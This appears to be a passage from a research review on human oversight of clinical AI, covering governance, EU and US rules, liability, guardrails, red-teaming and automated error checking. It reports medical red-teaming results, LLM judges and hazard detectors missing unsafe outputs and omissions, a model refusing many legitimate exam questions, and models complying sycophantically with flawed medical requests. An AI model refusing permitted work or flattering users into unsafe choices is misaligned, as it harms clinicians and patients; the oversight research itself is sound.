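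Akgün and Akgün's own advice for poorly resourced clinics nearly fails the test. They would limit these clinics to the first two tiers unless outside support is available, let the senior clinician on duty both classify and verify outputs, and accept a log that records only "reviewed" or "not reviewed". Nobody could tell from such a log whether the reviewer ever rejected anything. They make an exception for partial oversight if the institution documents the gaps and sets a date for closing them, so a small clinic would need that plan as well as the log.

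They also suspect that official labels increase over-reliance. In a second proposed experiment, clinicians would receive AI outputs containing false information, some of them labelled "certified". If the label did not increase over-reliance, they say, the idea of an epistemic placebo would be empirically empty. That test seems too strict, since a review without a reviewer fails to protect patients whether or not labels affect trust.

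### Dividing the work

Akgün and Akgün divide six duties among four parties. Their model separates the party responsible for doing a job from the party accountable for making sure it gets done.

| Duty | Main allocation |
|---|---|
| Validating the model for its use | Developer |
| Managing updates over the model's life | Developer |
| Assigning the output tier | Hospital |
| Verifying outputs | Clinical team does it, hospital is accountable |
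| Detecting harm | Clinical team does it, hospital is accountable, external auditor gives independent assurance |
| Keeping the audit trail | Hospital is accountable, external auditor gives independent assurance |

Akgün and Akgün illustrate the division with a junior clinician who accepts a drug interaction alert from a diagnostic tool without checking it and wrongly changes a patient's medication. The audit trail would show that the alert was a Tier 4 claim and that the verification required for that tier never happened, whereas an ordinary inquiry might look only at the clinician. They treat this as a failure of governance as well as an individual error, because the hospital was accountable for ensuring the check happened. Ideally, the system would have flagged the alert and delayed the medication change until a senior clinician reviewed it.

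The arrangement depends on the developer's cooperation, which the hospital may not get. If a developer updates a model and it begins to suggest diagnoses, the hospital has to reconsider the tier, but it may not know about the update. Akgün and Akgün acknowledge that vendors know more about their products and have their own commercial interests, and they recommend transparency clauses in contracts and independent audits. A clause requiring notice before any model change would be a good start.

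Pan and colleagues also make hospitals responsible for validating the tool locally. They want the body that approves each use to include people from clinical leadership, informatics, safety and legal compliance, so that the department that wants the tool does not decide alone.

### Reducing review as evidence builds up

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, base how much freedom a system gets on its track record. A new system may only monitor and raise alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it may make recommendations, and people review all of them. If there is convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably, it may act directly in a few clearly defined uses, still under supervision.

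This complements the output tiers, since a hospital could review every note from a new scribe closely and later relax the checks for routine follow-up visits. But the proposals disagree about whether a person needs to see every output. Akgün and Akgün hold that every output should pass at least one designated verification step before it enters clinical work. Zabolotnii and colleagues would have cheaper models screen outputs and stronger models examine the doubtful ones, so that people review only the high-risk or unresolved cases. They worry that too many false alarms would overload human reviewers.

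If a clinician has 30 minutes to review 60 drafts, they can spend 30 seconds on each, or five minutes on each of the six that software has flagged. Reviewing only the flagged drafts is safer if they contain nearly all the dangerous errors. If they contain only half, the other half reach patients without review.

Another weakness of staged autonomy is that the evidence of reliability comes largely from human reviewers, so a system can be given more autonomy because its reviewers are missing its mistakes. Planting errors in the system's output would show how often reviewers miss them, and so how far to trust that evidence. Zabolotnii and colleagues list the company healthPrecision among their affiliations, which is another reason to test their proposal independently.

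Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals loosens human review after the first 250 renewals and again after the next 1,000. If these counts were the only conditions, the system could move to lighter review even if physicians had overruled it 20 times in the first 250 renewals.

A threshold based on errors would be safer. If physicians checked all 1,250 renewals in the first two phases and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.24%, provided they had not missed any. The state could decide in advance whether that rate was acceptable for the drugs involved and how many errors would return the system to an earlier phase.

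The output tiers don't fit this case well, because a renewal is an action as well as text. Akgün and Akgün say their scheme may need to be fundamentally revised for autonomous AI agents. Pan and colleagues would let software carry out routine steps under a protocol but reserve the choice of treatment for physicians. Renewing the same drug at the same dose can look routine, and the pilot's exclusions keep it close to routine. But if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription, continuing the drug is also a choice of treatment.

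### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the July 2026 consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

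In December 2026, neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage. For high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. (Akgün and Akgün wrote before this change and expected the Act to apply fully by 2027. They also place medical devices under Annex III.)

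Even then, the duties may not apply to many tools. The Act will cover a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose suppliers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2027 and remain outside the rules for years. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, so the Act's reach will depend heavily on whether regulators count that as a significant change. Akgün and Akgün add that a tool used only for administrative drafting may not be high-risk, which could exclude some of the most common uses.

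Article 14 of the AI Act does not limit the miss rate or set a minimum reading time. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that its awareness requirement is hard to enforce. For example, a supplier might add an on-screen warning about over-reliance, but the clinician could still have only 30 seconds to review each draft.

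Technical standards could fill in the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published. That standard covers suppliers' quality management, and the rest are still in development.

Medical devices may also be moved out of this part of the Act before it takes effect. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving them into a category exempt from the high-risk requirements unless a further legal act applies specific ones, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. The Omnibus did not make this change, so the Act's requirements remain directly applicable, according to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the revision of the device laws to be the main forum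 for settling the question.

That revision is still under way. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has a stake in how much testing the law requires, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Hospitals can still use Articles 14 and 26 as a checklist, but they cannot assume that these articles legally bind suppliers.

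### American rules and international guidance

US federal law mostly regulates the software and leaves the states, the courts and the profession to govern how clinicians review its output. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work from medical information, not analyse medical images or signals, and support recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

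The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026. The revision allows for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA has been stricter about urgent decisions, when a clinician has little time to examine the reasons for a recommendation. The exemption does not cover recommendations to patients directly.

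It is debatable whether a language model can satisfy the condition about independent review. When a system displays the articles it retrieved, a clinician can read them but cannot see why the model gave one trial more weight than another. An explanation that the model writes afterwards may not describe how it produced the answer. The exemption also makes human review more important. The vendor avoids the FDA's scrutiny partly because a clinician can check the recommendation, so if nobody has time to check it, it reaches the patient without review by either the FDA or a clinician.

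California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, has a similar exception for human review. When health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters, the messages must include a notice that AI generated them and instructions for reaching a human. Neither is required if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

This gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts, and a patient may not need a warning about text that a doctor has properly checked. But the law does not specify what the reviewer must look for or require a record of the review. In the nausea case, a clinician who glanced at the advice about diet and pressed send could treat the message as reviewed, as could one who stopped to consider pregnancy, and the patient would see no notice either way. A clinic that relies on the exemption should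 at least record who reviewed each message and what they changed.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It recommends formal governance, transparency with patients, data protection, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The guidance is voluntary and does not specify how much a clinician must read or how many errors a reviewer may miss. Its recommendation on reporting could be particularly useful for review, because staff at one hospital may see a rare AI scribe error only once and mistake it for a colleague's error.

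The World Health Organization's guidance on large multimodal models, first published in 2024, is also advisory. Akgün and Akgün point to its warnings about misinformation and automation bias and its call for independent auditing. An auditor from outside the hospital has less reason to assume that whoever signed a note also checked it.

### Whether sign-off protects patients or moves the blame

Having a clinician sign an AI draft makes it easy to decide whom to blame if the patient comes to harm. Defenders of this arrangement can point out that the clinician usually knows the patient, has the last chance to stop an error, and will probably read more carefully if the consequences are personal. Patients also benefit from having someone identifiable to question. Pan and colleagues accept much of this and would keep physicians responsible for interpreting outputs and signing off on consequential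 decisions.

Critics reply that people can be held responsible for errors they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Atiku and colleagues raise a similar concern about reviewers who lack the means to check. If the vendor's contract requires a clinician to review every output and the hospital allows half a minute for each review, the vendor and the hospital can both blame the clinician for an error that their own choices made likely. They then have less reason to fix the software or the schedule.

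Each side is more persuasive about a different kind of error. The Davis physician whose draft note wrongly had the patient starting aspirin for ankle pain could have caught the mistake by reading the note, so personal responsibility might well have helped. But careful reading would not have revealed the interpreters' mistakes that scribes copied into their notes. Blaming the clinician for those mistakes would not protect the next patient, but a hospital could have a second interpreter check some of the recordings.

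Pan and colleagues would therefore divide accountability according to who controls what. Physicians would answer for their judgment in individual cases, hospitals for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the model's design, updates and known limitations. Pan and colleagues warn against concentrating liability on physicians for failures of the whole system. Sharing responsibility among more parties could, however, make it easier for each to blame another. Akgün and Akgün propose naming an owner for every duty before the tool goes live, which would at least show who had failed to do what.

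A hospital's chart of duties does not bind a court, however. In an American negligence case, a court would usually ask whether the clinician had acted as a reasonable professional would, and the hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence. Courts have long allowed makers of drugs and devices to meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. An AI vendor could argue that the same rule applies when a clinician reviews its product's output.

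European law is moving some of the risk towards manufacturers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The patient generally still has to show that the software was defective and caused the injury, which may be difficult if a clinician edited its text before it was used. The World Health Organization has also discussed no-fault funds, which compensate patients without proof of who made the mistake. These would help patients sooner, but would give vendors and hospitals little reason to improve unless they paid more into the fund when their systems did more harm.

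Strict responsibility also takes up physicians' time when the draft is correct. Zabolotnii and colleagues describe an accountability paradox, in which physicians still spend considerable time verifying good AI text because they remain professionally and legally answerable for it. A hospital that wants to save time might tell staff to check less but leave them liable. It would be fairer for the hospital to put the expected check in writing, including how long it should take and which sources the reviewer must consult, and to accept responsibility for errors that this check could not have caught. In Utah's last phase, no physician would review most renewals, so the state and the company need to decide who is responsible for a wrong one before the sampling begins.

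## Safeguards built into the system before a clinician sees the output

Clinicians have limited time for review, so hospitals and vendors also try to stop errors before a draft reaches anyone. They can restrict the questions and data that enter the system, give the model trusted sources, tell it when to decline to answer, limit the advice it gives, and pass emergencies to a person. These safeguards apply in roughly that order.

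### Limits on questions and data

A hospital can restrict who uses a tool, which patients it is used for and which tasks it performs. For example, the software might accept questions about doses only from staff who can prescribe. The hospital can also restrict the data the tool receives, by removing names before text leaves the hospital or by blocking an old medication list that could mislead the model.

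These limits work only if someone can tell in advance what a request is about. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested Google's AMIE with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. AMIE interviewed each patient by text chat up to five days before the visit. The researchers excluded patients known to be pregnant and those with mental health complaints, and clinic staff had already checked that nobody needed emergency care. Even so, two of the 114 patients who started a chat had an excluded concern, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. In both cases, the reason for the visit in the patient's record differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A check at booking cannot catch such a mismatch, so the software has to keep checking during the conversation.

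Limits can also block or divert questions that are safe to answer. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Ordinary health questions could easily touch on biology. If a filter sends some of a hospital's questions to another model, the hospital's tests of the main model do not cover that other model's answers. The article also cites a test in which one model declined 102 of 250 image-based neurosurgery exam questions, while another attempted them all. A clinician who keeps getting refusals may turn to a chatbot that the hospital has not approved.

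### Retrieval from chosen sources

In retrieval-augmented generation, the method OpenEvidence uses, developers first split the chosen documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the question before the model writes an answer. A hospital can update the documents without retraining the model.

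In *Context-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Artificial Intelligence in Urology* (2025), Sriram, Maheswaran and colleagues describe a retrieval system they built from urology textbooks, guidelines and journal articles. They compared its answers to 150 questions with those of four Llama models without retrieval. They report that the retrieval system gave the better answer in 88.5% of cases on average, although the figures in their table average 89%. It outperformed even a model almost nine times its size. When a user asked about an invented disease, "Aadhises", the system replied that this was not a recognised condition and advised the user to see a doctor.

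This is weak evidence that the answers were safe. One language model wrote the questions and another compared the answers, and it could pick a winner even when both answers were wrong. Its instructions warned against assuming that retrieval was always right, which suggests that the judge was not blinded to which system produced each answer. Urologists reviewed 50 answers, but the paper does not report their ratings. The paper demonstrates the refusal only once. To show a model treating an invented disease as real, Sriram and colleagues used Llama 2, which is older than the model in their own system, so retrieval may not explain the difference. Heydari and Alavi nevertheless gave the study full marks for quality in their review.

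In the pilot study *Development and Evaluation of an Augmented Artificial Intelligence Model for Urogynecology Queries*, urogynaecologists similarly preferred answers based on a professional association's patient leaflets to standard ChatGPT's in 81% of cases. Like the urology result, this figure measures preference and does not count dangerous errors.

A much larger evaluation found that retrieval can make answers worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine answers to 200 questions from two models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with and without retrieval. The system retrieved 16 passages for each question. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions none were. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received and cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones. With retrieval,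 the share of its answers without factual errors fell from 68% to 62%.

Both models are now old. Improving retrieval by filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.4 and 6.6 percentage points on two difficult sets of exam questions. Accuracy did not improve on three easier sets, where the model already did well.

Retrieval does not prevent omissions, because the software looks for text that resembles the question. If a patient taking an acid reflux drug writes about nausea, the closest passages will probably be about reflux drugs and nausea. A passage about pregnancy tests may rank too low to be passed to the model. Even if it reaches the model, the model may not use it.

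Splitting documents into passages can also cause the model to give a wrong answer from a correct source. Suppose a guideline gives the usual dose of a drug and says in the next paragraph to halve it for patients with kidney failure. If the split falls between those paragraphs, the model may receive only the first. A reviewer who opens the link and reads only the quoted passage will not find the mistake.

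### Instructions to abstain

If neither the record nor the retrieved sources contain an answer, the model should ideally decline to give one. Developers can include this in the system's standing instructions, for example by telling the model to write "not in the record" rather than guess a vaccination date.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer multiple-choice medical exam questions. They gave the models each question in its original form, then added an option to abstain, removed a key fact, or did both. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding the option had far more effect than removing the key fact, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. This is a problem for clinical use, where a missing fact should matter more than the layout of the question.

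The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of plausible answers. In its simplest version, each answer gets a score of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. Using questions with known answers, the researchers choose a cut-off *q* so that the correct answer scores *q* or less about 90% of the time. For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores *q* or less.

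Suppose *q* is 0.85, and a model gives heart failure a probability of 0.6, lung disease 0.3 and asthma 0.1. The set then contains heart failure and lung disease, and a developer could make the system abstain whenever the set contains more than one answer. This is harder with a drafted letter, which has no fixed list of answers. Some vendors also withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did for its reasoning models.

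Abstention also conflicts with helpfulness, which developers usually want from a model. *When helpfulness backfires* describes how overemphasizing helpfulness can lead models to comply with flawed medical requests. A doctor who asks for a letter explaining why a patient needs a drug may get a persuasive one even if the patient should not take the drug.

A refusal is more useful if the question then goes to someone who can answer it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* describes ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot for community health workers in India. If ASHABot cannot answer a question, it passes it to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer. The midwives do not see questions that the chatbot answers confidently but wrongly.

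### Withholding individual advice: g-AMIE

Google researchers published that paper in July 2025. It is mainly about g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), the version that interviews patients but leaves individual advice to a physician. Individual advice means diagnosing a particular patient or recommending treatment, tests, referrals or lifestyle changes for them.

One part of g-AMIE interviews the patient. It takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks questions to distinguish between them, and gives the patient a summary to correct. Another part checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites it up to three times if it contains individual advice. After the interview, the system writes a note containing the patient's account, any objective findings, an assessment and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The supervising physician sees the transcript, note and message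 on one screen, can edit the note and message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested g-AMIE in 60 simulated text consultations with actors as patients. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold individual advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, supervised the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Nineteen more physicians rated the results.

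| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI system | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

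The guardrail kept g-AMIE from giving advice about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants kept themselves from giving it. A single rater assessed each interview and found no definite case of advice from g-AMIE, though one borderline reply told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. The guardrail's performance is hard to measure exactly because people disagree about what counts as advice. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on only 80% of the replies.

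The physicians' review did not reliably improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. Their edits made the list of possible diagnoses better in four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13. In 43.3% of scenarios, raters thought the supervisor had not edited the patient message appropriately. Edits did generally improve the human interviewers' diagnoses. The difference could be regression to the mean, since g-AMIE's lists started out better and had less room to improve.

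Review was still useful in ways that these ratings may not capture. The supervisors consistently corrected false statements in the notes, often added urgent referrals or safety advice, and improved g-AMIE's follow-up plans. Some of the mistakes were potentially serious. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore judged gallbladder inflammation less likely. A physician could find that mistake by reading the transcript. g-AMIE's patient interviews also missed some warning signs, covering on average 64.2% of those listed for each scenario, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups. Supervisors who were interviewed said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient directly.

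Supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study. The saving might be different in a clinic, where physicians can examine patients and hear their voices. The human interviewers had no training in this unfamiliar way of working, so the trial probably understates how well they could perform. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the trial and employed all its authors. The trial had no group in which AMIE worked without the guardrail, so it cannot show whether withholding advice made care safer.

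Google's later study with real patients relaxed this limit. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses before they saw a clinician, but presented them tentatively as points to discuss at the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues report that the list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. The clinician was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary before the visit, but in 16 of 60 survey responses, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either.

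### Passing emergencies to a person

In that study, a physician also watched every chat live. The physician could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the AI caused significant distress, if clinical harm seemed possible, or if the patient asked. None of the 100 completed chats had to be stopped, though the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). Supervisors spoke to three patients. In one case the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, in another the supervisor explained when to seek emergency care, and in the third the supervisor corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

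Watching every chat takes a physician as long as the chat itself. The French company Alan gives general practitioners a little more flexibility with its chatbot, Mo, but they must still rate each reply within 15 minutes. When there are many messages, hospitals would like software to pick out the urgent ones.

Software that looks for emergencies can miss a dangerous message or raise an alarm about a harmless one. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces the misses but gives clinicians more to read. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, measured both kinds of error on 2,000 messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing the software's predictions, and the final labels marked 165 as hazardous. The hazards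 included mental health symptoms, problems in pregnancy and overdoses in children.

| Method | Hazardous messages caught | Harmless messages correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Keyword and pattern rules | 6.1% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Simple classifier based on word frequencies | 97.0% | 9.3% |

The language models had instructions to put safety first and escalate if in doubt, but even the best of them missed about two-thirds of the hazards. The simple classifier caught nearly all the hazards because it flagged 91% of all messages. The researchers had decided in advance that software working without a clinician should score at least 80% on both measures, and none of the methods or combinations they tried came close.

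Tests on invented cases can be misleading about whether retrieval helps. The researchers used retrieval to give each language model eight messages that physicians had already labelled and that were similar to the one being assessed. On 41 scenarios written by physicians, this raised the share of hazards that Claude caught from 81.5% to 100%, but on real patient messages the share fell from 29.7% to 21.8%. GPT-5.5 also caught more hazards in the scenarios and fewer in the real messages. The patients wrote more simply and colloquially than the physicians, so the retrieved examples may have been less helpful for their messages.

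Adding more guardrails did not solve the problem either. Basu and colleagues combined a safety prompt, a content filter, retrieval and a trained classifier, and raised an alarm only if the classifier and the language model agreed. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more emergencies. If two independent detectors each catch 80% of emergencies, requiring both to agree catches only 64%. Letting either one raise the alarm catches 96%, but clinicians also get the false alarms from both.

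Two arrangements reached the study's target of catching at least 80% of hazards when clinicians read the flagged messages. The first caught 85.5% and sent clinicians 729 of every 1,000 messages, while the second caught 93.9% and sent them 878. Clinicians who read 729 messages chosen at random would see, on average, about 73% of the hazards, so the software's selection was only moderately better than chance. Of the messages the second arrangement left unread, 4.1% were hazardous, about half the overall rate. A clinic that can read 878 of every 1,000 messages might do better to read them all and use the software to decide which to open first.

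These results may not apply to other clinics. The patients averaged about four emergency department visits a year, roughly four times the national figure for adults on Medicaid. The software received one message at a time and could not ask a follow-up question. The simple classifier, unlike the language models, was trained on local messages. Newer models may do better, but the problem is not limited to these patients. Basu and colleagues cite a test in which a consumer chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

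### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers give a system difficult or misleading requests to find out how it fails. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, tested 11 models on 690 scenarios written by clinicians. Some scenarios left out context, contained contradictory details or changed the patient's demographic characteristics. Average scores ranged from 0.791 to 0.984 out of 1.

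A model with a high average score could still fail dangerously in a particular scenario. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, as did two other models. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor for the worst scores as well as the average, and read the answers that received them.

GPT-5, one of the models being tested, also graded the answers. People checked about 10% of the answers, including all those the researchers considered high-risk. Most of their corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. In these cases, models sometimes gave coherent but unsafe advice. GPT-5 tended to score this advice too highly when sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step, a mistake that a busy clinician could easily make too.

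The human reviewers also found that some models changed their recommendations for no clinical reason when the patient's demographic details changed. Someone reading one patient's draft cannot see this, because it only shows up when the same case is run with different demographic details. Other answers contained correct statements but put the priorities in the wrong order.

All the authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical AI software. Several of the models the study tested are now old, and it tested them without the retrieval, filters and escalation rules that a hospital might add. The results therefore show what those guardrails would need to catch, but not whether they would catch it.

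Developers can also train a model to be safer, but the gains may be small. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model on clinician-checked examples and reduced unsafe outputs under adversarial testing by only about 3% to 5% compared with the original model. A hospital still needs to test the finished product with all its guardrails on, and to repeat the tests when the vendor changes the model. Such changes can be unrelated to safety. Halfway through the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues moved AMIE to a faster model because patients were waiting too long for replies.

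## Software that checks model output for errors

Some errors get past every guardrail, so hospitals and vendors also run software that flags anything that looks wrong in the finished draft. The software may compare the draft with the patient's record, ask the model the same question several times, or have another model grade the draft. All three methods detect false statements more easily than omissions.

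### Checking each claim against the record

In claim-level verification, software splits a draft into single statements and looks for evidence to support each one. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. A language model rewrites the summary as short statements, such as "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock". The software breaks the patient's notes into similar short facts and stores them in a searchable database. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. The language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

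In the summary of a 77-year-old man's case of an infected bile duct, the system found support for 27 of 30 statements. It marked the statement about septic shock as unsupported, because the nurses' notes showed that staff had intubated him for a procedure. It also found no mention in the notes of the vomiting described in the summary.

To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. On AI-written summaries, the software's labels matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time. PhysioNet, the archive that holds the data, dates the final paper to December 2025. The best configuration in that paper reached 93.2%, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three AI scribes.

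Chung and colleagues compare the software's 92.7% agreement with a consensus of clinicians to the 88.5% agreement between individual clinicians, and suggest that the software checks facts better than the average clinician. This comparison is biased in the software's favor. A consensus contains fewer errors than one clinician's labels, so a single clinician would probably also match the consensus more than 88.5% of the time.

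Most of the agreement also concerns statements that are plainly true. When at least one clinician had labelled an AI-written statement as unsupported, agreement among the three fell to about a third, which is roughly what happens if one clinician objects and the other two agree with each other. Under a majority vote, those two then overrule the objector, who may have been the only one to notice the error.

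The method has several blind spots:

- It examines only what the draft contains, so it cannot find omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.
- It treats the record as true, so a summary that repeats a wrong diagnosis from a signed note will pass.
- It cannot confirm anything new. A patient's first mention of chest pain will not be in earlier notes, so software that checks an ambient scribe's draft needs the transcript as well.
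- It can split a sentence wrongly. One summary listed several tests and then several findings, and the software extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes.

Vendors can also have the model attach a quotation to each claim so that a clinician can check it quickly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 invented clinical questions, using four practice guidelines as sources. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For example, a quotation might confirm that a guideline recommends a drug but not the dose given in the same claim. A reviewer therefore has to compare every detail of the claim with the quotation.

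Other systems correct the errors they find. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes software that splits an answer into facts, checks each against newly retrieved passages, and rewrites the false ones, repeating the cycle up to three times. This could save the clinician some work, but it hides which parts of the original answer were doubtful unless the software shows its changes.

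### Asking the same question repeatedly

A language model usually chooses words with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Repeated sampling uses this to estimate how uncertain the model is. The software puts the same request to the model several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out they are. One common measure is the entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The entropy is zero when all the answers agree, and about 0.5 when four of five answers give a dose of 5 mg and one gives 50 mg. The software can then flag an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

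In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) rechecked the answers in an existing test set of medical risk scores. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each score five times from a description of the patient. If at least four runs agreed, they accepted the answer, and otherwise they deferred the case. Physicians worked through 50 of the cases where the old and new answers differed most.

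The physicians agreed with the new answer in 74% of those cases. In the other 13, at least four runs had given the same answer, but the physician did not reach it. The cases were unusually contentious, and only one physician worked on each, so some of the physicians' answers may have been wrong too. Still, these disagreements show that a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

Repeated sampling is best at catching errors that vary from run to run, such as an invented date. It misses errors whose cause is the same in every run, such as an outdated medication list that gives each draft the same wrong dose. It finds an omission only if some of the drafts include the missing fact. In the nausea case, if all five drafts had given advice about diet and none had asked about pregnancy, the software would have reported complete agreement.

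### Grading by an LLM judge

An LLM judge can assess qualities that are hard to check fact by fact, such as whether a summary is well organised. Clinicians first write a rubric, a list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. The software gives the judge the rubric, the draft and usually the source material. The judge then scores the draft on each criterion, passes or fails it, or chooses the better of two drafts. Researchers compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with those of clinicians.

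*Artificial Authority* describes an automated judge that graded summaries of patient records using a rubric with nine criteria, including accuracy and thoroughness. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The judge took 22 seconds per summary, while physicians took about ten minutes.

An AI model that checks for errors can reach very different verdicts depending on its instructions. In their audit of three AI scribes, Fox and colleagues had one AI model propose errors, then had that model and one from another company try to refute them. They reran this second step on 1,295 proposed errors with the same model and evidence. The model confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A vendor's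 error rate therefore means little unless the vendor discloses the instructions it gave the checking model.

The strict standard produced reliable findings but missed real problems. A physician on the research team, who did not know which errors the models had confirmed, upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors. The physician also judged all nine of the rejected errors examined to be genuine. The researchers had picked those nine from rejected errors that the models rated as important.

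### Why judges miss omissions

The same team tested omissions directly in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one complete note and an otherwise identical note containing a single error. They then measured how often an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 50%.

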